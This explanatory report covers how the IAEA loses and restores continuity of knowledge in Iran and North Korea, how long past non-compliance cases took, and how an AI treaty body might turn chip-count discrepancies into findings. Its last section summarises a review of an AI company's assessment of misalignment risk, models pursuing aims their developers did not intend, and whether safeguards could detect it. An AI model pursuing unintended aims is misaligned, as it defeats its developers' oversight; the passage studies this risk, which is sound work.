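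## When monitoring stops and knowledge is lost

The Board's finding against Iran concerned uranium that Iran had never declared. Since June 2025, the IAEA has also been unable to account for uranium that Iran had declared and inspectors had measured. The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge," its term for an unbroken record of where material and equipment are.

### How inspectors keep the record

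After measuring a container, inspectors can close it with a seal that nobody can open and refit without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact on their next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement instead of repeating it. Where staff have to handle the material, cameras film them, and inspectors later compare the pictures with the operator's records.

These methods back each other up. If a camera fails for a week, intact seals can still show that the containers stayed shut. If both fail, inspectors have to measure the contents again.

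Under *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA may attach seals and install its own equipment only as agreed with the state. At larger plants, routine inspections may be no more intensive than the agency needs to maintain continuity of knowledge. If the containment of nuclear material changes unexpectedly, making unauthorized removal possible, the state must send the agency a special report without delay.

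### What inspectors can measure again

Suppose a store held 100 kg of highly enriched uranium when the cameras stopped, and inspectors return a year later. If they find 100 kg of the same uranium, they can confirm that nobody has diverted it, even without footage from that year. If they find 90 kg, they know that 10 kg is missing, but not when it was removed or where it went.

A workshop that makes centrifuges is much harder to catch up on. Suppose it can make up to 100 centrifuges a month and nobody watches it for a year. The state then shows inspectors 700 new centrifuges, which they can count, but up to 500 more may exist elsewhere. Purchase and production records can narrow the range, but the state keeps those records. Every further month without monitoring can add as many as 100 centrifuges to the uncertainty.

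| What happened during the gap | What inspectors can do afterwards | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uranium stayed in its containers | Weigh and sample it, then compare it with the last verified figures | Very little |
| Bombs hit a plant with uranium inside | Recover and measure what is left | How much escaped or lies in the rubble, and whether somebody removed any |
| The state moved uranium | Measure it in the new place, if they know where that is | Whether all of it arrived there |
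| A workshop made centrifuges | Count the machines they see and study the records | Whether there are others |

### February 2021: Iran keeps the recordings

The 2015 nuclear deal let the IAEA monitor more than Iran's safeguards agreement required, including the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal and stopped applying its Additional Protocol.

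Grossi had flown to Tehran a few days earlier and negotiated a temporary understanding. The cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. With the recordings, IAEA staff could have filled the gap by checking Iran's production figures months later.

The plan depended on the equipment surviving. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras, and inspectors never recovered its recording.

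Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version normally allowed a state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA maintains that Iran accepted the new version in 2003 and cannot drop it without the agency's agreement.

### June 2022: Iran removes the cameras

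In June 2022, around the time of the Board's resolution on the undeclared locations, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. About 40 cameras remained at places where the safeguards agreement required monitoring. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to piece together what had happened.

From then on there were no recordings for Iran to hand over. The IAEA told the Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, some of their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that this knowledge could not be restored. To restart monitoring, it would need a new baseline, or fresh count, based on Iran's production records and the recordings from before June 2022. Even then the baseline would be uncertain, and more so the longer the gap lasted.

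Iran let the IAEA put cameras back in some workshops in 2023, but again kept the recordings. In June 2026 the agency still could not give any figure for Iran's centrifuges, because inspectors had not had access to the workshops since February 2021.

Apart from the dispute over design information, the cuts of 2021 and 2022 mostly affected monitoring that went beyond Iran's safeguards agreement. Inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants and measuring the uranium. By June 2025 the agency could therefore estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but it could not estimate how many centrifuges Iran had.

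### June 2025: the uranium goes unverified

When Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons, and Iran agreed. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The agency estimated the other 8 kg partly from the plants' past operating records. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors last saw this stockpile on 10 June 2025, according to Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026).

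The uranium may no longer be where inspectors last saw it. On the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer to another place, as the IAEA recounted that September. Iran has since given the agency no information about the material at the bombed plants.

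In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about all the declared nuclear material at those plants. To restore it, the agency needs a special report from Iran on the enriched uranium, updated design information, and access to check both. Much of this uranium is in principle easier to account for than the centrifuges, because inspectors know how much there was and can measure it again if Iran makes it available. The bombing has made the uranium harder to account for, since Iran could attribute any that is missing to the damage.

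The agency warned Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025 therefore contains no conclusion about the material the agency could not verify, including what the IAEA Board called "a large amount of high enriched uranium". The missing conclusion means that the agency can no longer rule out diversion, not that it has found any.

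### The Cairo agreement

Iran and the IAEA spent the summer of 2025 negotiating how inspections could resume. In August Iran proposed that the agency request each visit to an undamaged plant separately. For damaged plants, Iran would send a report within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate access. The agency insisted that any arrangement stay within the existing safeguards agreement.

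Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September. Under it, the IAEA would continue to give advance notice of inspections at undamaged plants. Iran would report on the damaged plants and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", but the agreement set no date.

Less than three weeks later, the Security Council's old sanctions on Iran came back into force. Iran responded by saying it would suspend the agreement, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). It formally ended the agreement only on 20 November, the day the Board demanded full information on the uranium. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that Araghchi said the Board's resolution had "disrupted the process".

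The agreement had lasted 72 days. By mid-November inspectors had been to seven of the thirteen undamaged facilities but to none of the bombed ones, and Iran had not sent the promised report. Some visits continued after the agreement ended, and by late February 2026 inspectors had been to every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that contained no nuclear material.

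The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more. Since then, its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. That plant runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so the visits give the IAEA no information about Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

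Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found the country in non-compliance. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began and they have never seen the plant.

On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed the plant was in the tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Grossi thought Iran was keeping a significant amount of its most highly enriched uranium. Iran had told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but had not said whether there was uranium inside.

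The gaps of 2021, 2022 and 2025 add to the concern about this plant. If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, it should have given the agency the plant's design when it decided to build it. The agency has no count of Iran's centrifuges, so it cannot tell how many Iran could have installed there. It also cannot establish whether any of the missing uranium has reached the plant. None of this shows that the plant is operating. Davenport thinks some of Iran's centrifuges probably survived the bombing, possibly at this plant.

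### Can an attack excuse a halt?

In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". That November it argued that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, as reported in the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. Iran's foreign ministry also accused the agency of failing to name the attacks as the main cause of the disruption, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

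The danger was real enough that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors, and Grossi reminded the Board that the agency's General Conference regards attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law. But he told Iran that cooperation under its safeguards agreement could not depend on perceived threats ending, and that it could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The Board took the same position in June 2026.

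Iran also withheld much that safety concerns don't explain. It could have written a report on its uranium without sending anyone into a damaged tunnel. The IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November 2026 that, according to Grossi, no technical reason currently prevented access to the bombed plants (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

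Iran has a better argument about secrecy, because a leaked report on where it keeps its uranium could serve as a list of targets. In its November letter, Iran stressed the need for confidentiality and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The agency has a duty to protect such information, but Iran would have to trust it to do so.

Paragraph 76(d) of INFCIRC/153 covers situations of this kind. It requires the state and the IAEA to agree on arrangements when access is limited. A state can conclude without the IAEA's consent that "unusual circumstances require extended limitations on access", and the paragraph sets no time limit. The Director General must report each arrangement to the Board.

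Such an arrangement could, for example, let inspectors measure containers away from where the state stores them. The Cairo agreement served much the same purpose as the paragraph. The paragraph requires arrangements while the unusual circumstances last, but Iran's later position is that the threats must end first. The paragraph provides no remedy if the two sides fail to agree, so the agency then has to turn to the Board.

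### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

North Korea ended monitoring more abruptly. IAEA seals and cameras had helped confirm the 1994 plutonium freeze at Yongbyon, where about 8,000 used fuel rods were stored. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and later said it had extracted the plutonium from all the rods.

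The seals and cameras gave other governments prompt warning, though they could not stop North Korea. Because inspectors knew roughly how many rods there were, outsiders could also estimate how much plutonium North Korea might have obtained. Similarly, the IAEA's last figures for Iran's uranium still show how much material Iran has to account for, even though nobody can confirm where it is.

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown agreed in talks with the United States and four other countries. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested its second nuclear weapon the following month.

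Iran has not announced that it is leaving the NPT, and it still admits inspectors to Bushehr. The IAEA therefore has a legal claim to access and some contact with Iranian officials, neither of which it had in practice in North Korea after 2009. In both countries, however, it depends largely on satellite images to monitor places its inspectors cannot enter.

North Korea also showed how much a state can build after monitoring stops. In November 2010 it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, to Yongbyon and showed him a hall that its officials said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a fuel plant that the IAEA had monitored until 19 months earlier.

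## Detection goals in months, resolution in years

When the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, inspectors had not seen the country's highly enriched uranium for fifteen months. The IAEA aims to check such material every month. Its investigation of Iran's undeclared locations had taken about eight years, and no rule had set a deadline for it.

### How the IAEA sets its timeliness goals

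The timeliness goals depend on how fast a state could turn stolen or diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. IAEA staff identified the steps for each kind of material and estimated how long they would take, which gave the conversion time. The table combines the estimates in the IAEA's glossary with the goals in its 2014 document on state-level safeguards:

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
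|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium in compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume that the state has already built all the plants it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Most states could not work this fast. However, the estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

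Even if the IAEA meets its detection goals, it may detect a loss too late. If a state took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could finish making the metal parts for a weapon about three weeks before the next one. For used fuel and low enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time, so a state that worked faster than that could also finish before the IAEA detected the loss.

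The IAEA also plans each check to have a high (90%), medium (50%) or low (20%) chance of finding a loss, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Checks on material that can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor are assigned the higher chances.

The sampling formula for containers shows how much work each detection probability requires. In a store of 100 containers where a diverter would have to empty at least four, inspectors need to measure 44 containers for a 90% chance of picking an emptied one, 16 for a 50% chance and 6 for a 20% chance. If the loss persists and inspectors draw a new sample each month, three checks at 50% give a combined chance of about 88%, but the third check comes two months after the first.

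Inspectors can make some checks remotely. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had 278 camera and radiation-monitoring systems sending data from 123 plants in 22 states. It had also arranged for unannounced inspections at dozens of plants.

### Why investigations have no time limit

The timeliness goals are targets for the IAEA's own work. On 30 July 2025, 50 days after inspectors last saw Iran's highly enriched uranium, the IAEA wrote to Iran that verification was overdue under the one-month goal. By June 2026 the IAEA was calling verification "long overdue". Missing the goal left the agency less and less able to give assurance about the uranium, but it did not trigger a finding or a sanction.

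The goals also apply only to material the IAEA knows about. It can schedule monthly checks of a declared store, but not of a secret plant. Iran's undeclared pilot plant at Varamin closed in 2003, and inspectors first sampled it in 2020.

States have no general deadline for answering the IAEA's questions. The 2014 document says several times that the agency will follow up anomalies, questions and inconsistencies "in a timely manner", but does not define the phrase. The Additional Protocol can require a state to admit inspectors within a day, but sets no deadline for the state to explain what they find. The Board has no deadline either.

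### How long the cases took

The table follows each case from the first sign of a problem to the Board's decision and any referral. The numbers in brackets are months since the previous step, rounded:

| Case | First sign | First question to the state | First report to the Board | Finding, or closure without one | Referral | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | May 1991 | May–June 1991 | July 1991 | Finding, July 1991 | July 1991 | 2 |
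| Romania | April 1992 | Not needed | June 1992 (2) | Finding, June 1992 (0) | June 1992 (0) | 2 |
| North Korea | From May 1992 | Autumn 1992 (about 4) | February 1993 (about 5) | Finding, April 1993 (1) | April 1993 (0) | About 10 |
| South Korea, plutonium | November 1997 | December 1999 (25) | September 2004 (57) | Closed, November 2004 (2) | None | 84 |
| Iran, first case | August 2002 | September 2002 (1) | June 2003 (9) | Finding, September 2005 (28) | February 2006 (4) | 42 |
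| Libya | December 2003 | Not needed | February 2004 (2) | Finding, March 2004 (1) | March 2004 (0) | 3 |
| Egypt | 2004 | September 2004 | February 2005 (5) | Closed, early 2005 (about 1) | None | At least 6 |
| Syria | September 2007 | By June 2008 | June 2008 (9 since first sign) | Finding, June 2011 (36) | June 2011 (0) | 45 |
| Iran, second case | September 2018 | January 2019 (4) | November 2019 (10) | Finding, June 2025 (67) | September 2026 (15) | 96 |

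The quickest cases were unusual. Romania and Libya reported themselves, and in Iraq the Security Council had given inspectors sweeping powers after a war. Egypt's case was short partly because the Board closed it before the Secretariat had finished.

The long cases were slow at different stages. In South Korea, 82 of the 84 months passed before the Board heard about the problem. In the second Iranian case, 82 of the 96 months passed after the head of the Department of Safeguards told the Board about Turquzabad. Faster reporting to the Board could therefore have shortened the South Korean case considerably but would have made little difference to the Iranian one.

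These totals exclude the years before anybody noticed the activity, and the IAEA may still have unanswered questions after it refers a case. Syria's case ended only in September 2026, nineteen years after the bombing at Dair Alzour. The two Iranian cases also overlap in substance. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* treats them as investigations separated by a pause from 2015 to 2018. Together, they span 24 years from the first question to the latest referral.

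### What caused the delays

**Laboratory work** took weeks or months. Inspectors sampled Turquzabad in February 2019, and the Board heard about the site that November. So analysis, evaluation and exchanges with Iran up to then took less than nine months in total, under a tenth of the case's total length.

Waiting for another country to provide evidence can take longer than analysing it. The IAEA waited almost two years for Pakistan's centrifuge parts, but reported on the results about four months after the parts arrived.

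The accused state can cause much longer delays. South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment 51 months after the Secretariat asked about it. Syria promised a detailed answer in 2012 and still had not given it more than a decade later.

Iran answered many questions, but its answers often led to more. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group in Washington, the IAEA wrote that Iran's inaccurate and sometimes contradictory explanations had seriously obstructed its work. In August 2023 Iran promised information on what had happened to the dismantled containers from Turquzabad, but the IAEA reported that Iran had not provided it by February 2025.

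The Secretariat's caution is clearest in the South Korean case, where it waited 25 months to ask the government about the two plutonium-bearing particles. Caution about a new sampling method was reasonable, but two years is a long time to wait to ask a private question, which does not have to be an accusation. The Secretariat also took about four months to ask Iran about Turquzabad.

Some delays have more than one cause. The IAEA measured the uranium from Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in March 2022 but did not tell Iran until May 2024 that the laboratory's own accounts contained an unexplained shortfall. For most of that time, the agency was waiting for Iran to correct the accounts of the plant that had received the uranium.

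**Board politics** explains the gaps between a documented breach and a decision. The Board first found Iran non-compliant 22 months after receiving the report that described the breaches. In the second case, it declared in June 2022 that questions remained open because of "insufficient substantive cooperation by Iran", but it did not call such conduct non-compliance until three years later. The Secretariat produced more evidence in between, but the Board based its finding on a problem it had already identified in 2022.

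The Board then waited another fifteen months before referring the case, to give diplomacy more time. The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that the June 2026 resolution again did not include a referral.

### Would deadlines help?

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt argued that the Board should have passed a resolution in November 2008 demanding that Syria provide immediate access to the relevant documents and places. Under his proposal, if Syria had not complied within 30 days, the Board would have asked the Director General to carry out a special inspection.

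Syria might well have refused. But the Board could then have made a non-compliance finding for obstruction in early 2009, more than two years before it acted, without having to decide whether the destroyed building had been a reactor. However, the proposal would not necessarily have gained inspectors access, as North Korea's response to a similar deadline in 1993 showed.

A state can also meet a deadline without settling the question, as Iran did under the 2015 road map. Deadlines work better when they apply to an assessment that the IAEA can complete with or without the state's help. In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive report on Iran by spring 2025. The Secretariat delivered it on 31 May, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance twelve days later.

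### Automatic consequences after a finding

Goldschmidt also wanted the Security Council to agree on some consequences before the next case arose. One standing resolution would require a state to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation temporarily if it was found in non-compliance and failed to cooperate fully. Under another, a state that announced its withdrawal from the NPT after such a finding would have to surrender the material and equipment it had received under safeguards. The Council would treat the withdrawal notice as a threat to international peace and security.

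The same approach could give inspectors wider access automatically after a finding. The Board cannot add to a state's obligations under its safeguards agreement, so access beyond the agreement would require the state's consent or a binding decision by the Security Council. But the Board could adopt a standing resolution committing itself to demand a special inspection whenever a state failed to cooperate after a finding.

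Agreeing on the steps in advance helps because the permanent members would not yet know whose ally the steps would affect. A permanent member could still veto the standing resolution, but once it was in force, the Council would not need a new vote to apply it to each state.

Automatic consequences could also make the Board slower. Its members hesitated for years over findings that required only a report to the Security Council. They might hesitate longer if a finding also shut down a country's enrichment plants. And a legal duty does not guarantee access, as the long wait to enter the building at Parchin showed.

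### Earlier reports to the Board

A less drastic proposal from Goldschmidt is for the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report to name states with unresolved problems, such as delayed access, missing material, inconclusive camera records and poor cooperation. The Board could then ask for details before the Secretariat was ready to allege a breach. Goldschmidt writes that naming states in this report has often had a positive effect, but doesn't give a count of cases.

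If the Secretariat had been required to report any question still open after a year, the Board would have learned about the plutonium particles in South Korea by the end of 2000, almost four years before it did. The Secretariat could have reported that the source was unknown and that South Korea denied separating plutonium. That would have been true, and less damaging than a claim of non-compliance.

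Even a careful report can harm an innocent state, especially if it leaks. Some early signs also have harmless explanations that take years to work out, as with most of the plutonium shortfall at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant. A fixed deadline for a finding could have led the IAEA to wrongly accuse Japan.

### What patience can and cannot achieve

The other argument for patience is that pressure can lead a state to reduce its remaining cooperation with the IAEA. Iran did so after the 2006 referral and again after the Board's resolution of November 2025. The Arms Control Association, which favoured negotiation in 2025, pointed out that the IAEA had found no evidence of a current secret programme. On that view, a deal that improved inspections was more valuable than a quick vote about old breaches.

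The record only partly supports this argument. Iran also restricted the IAEA's work in 2021, 2022 and 2023, before the Board made its second finding. These restrictions show that avoiding the word "non-compliance" was not enough to keep inspectors' access, though they do not prove that patience was useless, because some of them followed critical resolutions or American sanctions. The IAEA can also lose evidence while it waits, as it did at Lavisan-Shian, and this gives a state a reason to delay.

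Deadlines are therefore easier to justify for questions and reports than for findings. The IAEA can tell the Board that a question has gone unanswered for a year without knowing the answer. Requiring a vote on non-compliance by a fixed date is riskier. If a deadline had forced a vote on Iran in 2023 and the resolution had failed, Iran could have presented the result as an acquittal.

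## How an AI treaty body could reach compliance findings

No international body verifies how states or companies develop AI, so nobody has yet had to turn a suspicious signal from a data centre into a formal finding against a government. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework to include all countries.

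Researchers have written much more about how to detect a breach of an AI treaty than about how to decide that one has occurred. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce limits on AI chips, covers detection but does not specify the response, though other proposals go further.

### Proposals for an AI treaty

Early work examined whether anyone could verify an AI treaty. Mauricio Baker argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, the problems of verification would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. Wasil was more cautious in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) about what happens after inspectors find a breach, because enforcement depends heavily on the great powers.

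Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She discusses three in detail:

- **A database of open sources.** The IAEA's own system collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission, so Krawec rates its feasibility as high.
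- **Voluntary reports.** AI companies could publish more about incidents, outside audits and the results of safety tests. She rates this as medium, because it depends on the companies' goodwill.
- **Hardware inventories.** Companies would send a confidential list of all the chips and other equipment in each data centre to a central authority. She rates this as low, because no such authority exists.

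The tool closest to nuclear accounting is therefore the hardest to introduce. Krawec's main lesson from the IAEA is that the agency compares information from states, its own inspections and other sources, so one source can reveal an error in another.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal from Uppsala University, concentrates on what should trigger an inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Treaties between two states almost always had the two inspect each other, while treaties with many members used an organisation's inspectors about ten times as often. The proposed AI body would continuously monitor electricity data, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. The researchers want this because states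 have tended not to demand formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all intellectual tasks. Under the proposed procedure, an accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the concern, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can order a challenge inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. The Council then decides whether there was a violation, but the article on disputes sets no deadline or standard of proof for that decision.

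### What would stand in for each nuclear step

| Step in a nuclear case | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector or analyst notices a mismatch | A chip count, power reading or training record does not fit the declaration | Permitted work can look much the same |
| The Secretariat checks for its own errors | A second team repeats the count and compares it with delivery records | Companies hold most of the records |
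| The Secretariat questions the state | The treaty body questions the state, which asks the company | The government may not know the answer |
| Inspectors seek access and take samples | Inspectors enter the data centre, read logs and test models | The site also holds trade secrets and customers' data |
| The Director General reports to the Board | Technical staff report what they have established | No agreed scale for the strength of evidence |
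| The Board votes on non-compliance | A council of member states votes | The leading AI powers would probably be members |
| The Board refers the case to the Security Council | The council imposes its own measures or refers the case | China and the United States both have vetoes |

**Chip inventories** would replace the nuclear material accounts. One advantage is that chips, unlike plutonium powder, can have serial numbers, so inspectors can look for a particular missing chip as they would for a fuel assembly.

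Power use could provide a check that does not rely on the inventory. A data centre that draws far more electricity than its declared chips need may contain undeclared ones. However, power use is too coarse a measure to settle a discrepancy of 1%, because it varies with the chips' workload.

**Declared training runs** would allow something like a material balance for computing. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetical operations. The most a group of chips can have done is:

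total operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

Two thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can complete about 4.8 × 10²³ operations in a week. If the state has declared a run of only 10²³ operations on those chips, the body could ask about the remaining capacity. The difference alone would not justify an accusation, because the chips may have been idle or answering users' questions.

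Test results are the nearest equivalent to environmental samples. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical staff could require tests of declared models and run them at monitored sites. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule it out, because testers may prompt the model in the wrong way, just as inspectors may swab the wrong surface. The draft accounts for the possibility that someone may later find a method that makes an old model perform much better.

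**Incident reports** would correspond to the special reports that states must send the IAEA after an unusual loss of material. Scher and colleagues propose adding protection and asylum for whistleblowers, which IAEA safeguards do not offer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with tests on the hardware itself. The framework's designers do not yet consider that level feasible.

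### Where the comparison breaks down

A training run leaves logs and a file containing the finished model, usually kept by the company that produced them, but no isotopic trace. Inspectors also cannot draw up a material balance for models as they can for plutonium, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

There is also no agreed amount of computing above which a training run counts as dangerous. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is based on the physics of a bomb. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²², but they acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Their limit is deliberately cautious. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing as the 10²⁴ limit would allow. The limit also becomes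 less useful as training methods improve. If they become ten times as efficient, a run of 10²³ FLOP can produce a model that used to require 10²⁴.

A treaty could still define a breach as a training run that exceeds a numerical limit. Inspectors would then not have to judge whether the model was dangerous. This would make a breach easier to prove, but governments care more about the danger than the limit. The Uppsala researchers consider a judgement about danger unavoidable, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

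In AI, private companies hold most of the evidence. This is partly true of nuclear power too, but states have long licensed nuclear plants and kept accounts of their material. An AI company might know much more than its government about what happened in a data centre. South Korea's government said it had not known about its laboratory's enrichment work, but the safeguards agreement still bound it. An AI treaty would need the same rule, or a state could answer every question by saying the company had not told it.

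AI capabilities can also change within months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put this cycle of change at 6 to 24 months. The second Iranian case took eight years from the first sign to the referral, or at least four such cycles. A finding that late would concern models no longer in use.

### An invented case: 1,200 missing chips

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips at a data centre and the treaty body's inspectors count 98,800. The staff expect, from experience, recording errors with a standard deviation of 400 chips. For example, technicians replace broken chips without updating the list, and inspectors misread labels. The shortfall of 1,200 chips is three standard deviations. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, a shortfall at least this large should occur in about one count in 740.

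The chance that a measured gap means chips are missing also depends on how often chips go missing. Suppose 1,200 chips are missing in one count out of every hundred, and none are missing in the other 99. A measured gap of 1,200 is about 90 times as likely when the chips are missing as when they are not, but counts with nothing missing are 99 times as common, so the chance that chips are missing is only about 48%. Even if every state were honest, a body that made 200 such counts a year would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm of this size.

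The gap justifies an investigation but not a finding. The 36-hour, five-day and 24-hour deadlines in the schedule below come from the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others are invented.

| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count | Inspectors find 1,200 fewer chips than the state declared |
| 3 | Internal check | A second team recounts part of the site and finds no mistake by the inspectors |
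| 3 | Question | The body writes to the state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the letter and five days to answer |
| 8 | Answer | The state says the company moved 1,000 chips to another data centre, and lists their serial numbers |
| 9 | Access | The state opens the other data centre within 24 hours; over the next few days inspectors find 600 of the listed chips |
| 14 | Draft finding | Technical staff send their draft to the state |
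| 17 | Reply | The state's comments are due; it offers no new information |
| 18 | Report | Technical staff send the final report to the council |
| 21 | Decision | The council votes |

After the visit, the total is 600 chips short, or 1.5 standard deviations. Recording error alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one count in 15. But 400 of the 1,000 chips the state named were not where it said they were, which is a discrepancy regardless of the standard deviation. A body that looked only at the statistics might overlook this and close the case. The statistical test helped the body decide whom to question, and the state's answer then gave inspectors something more precise to check.

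The technical staff could grade their findings like this:

| Statement | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration was wrong | Very high | The state's own account, and 600 chips found at the other site |
| 400 listed chips are not at the second site | High | Serial numbers |
| Working chips are outside monitoring | Moderate | No record that anybody scrapped them, but the records are poor |
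| Somebody used them for a prohibited training run | No assessment | No evidence either way |

The council could find a failure to declare based on the first statement alone. It could then order the state to locate the remaining chips and accept extra monitoring, and say in the same resolution that it had not established that any prohibited training took place. If the company found the 400 chips in a warehouse the following week, the finding would still be correct and the state could quickly remedy the failure.

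If the state had refused access on day 9, the staff could have reported the refusal on day 10 without knowing where the chips were.

Three weeks is very fast by the IAEA's standards, but the amount of computing involved suggests that it is about right. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,200 chips need 24 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and 400 chips need 72 days. These times serve the same purpose as the IAEA's conversion times. Fast follow-up is not enough, however, because the time runs from when the chips leave the data centre, not from when inspectors count them. If inspectors come every three months, the chips could have been gone for almost that long by day 0.

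### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

In the invented case, the staff give a separate basis for each statement. An October 2026 review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, shows why that is useful. It covered one section of a *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, an American AI company, had published in August. The section was about misalignment, the possibility that Anthropic's models would pursue aims their developers did not intend. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

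In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

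Someone who read only the conclusion would have seen two organisations agreeing that the risk was low and missed their different reasons. Those reasons matter for the next model, because the risk may stay low as models improve if the safeguards work, but may not if it is low only because current models are not capable enough. An inspectorate that reported only "no indication of a breach" would also hide the basis for its finding. The IAEA's conclusions have this weakness, since it can use the same sentence about declared material after years of thorough inspection or after much more limited access.

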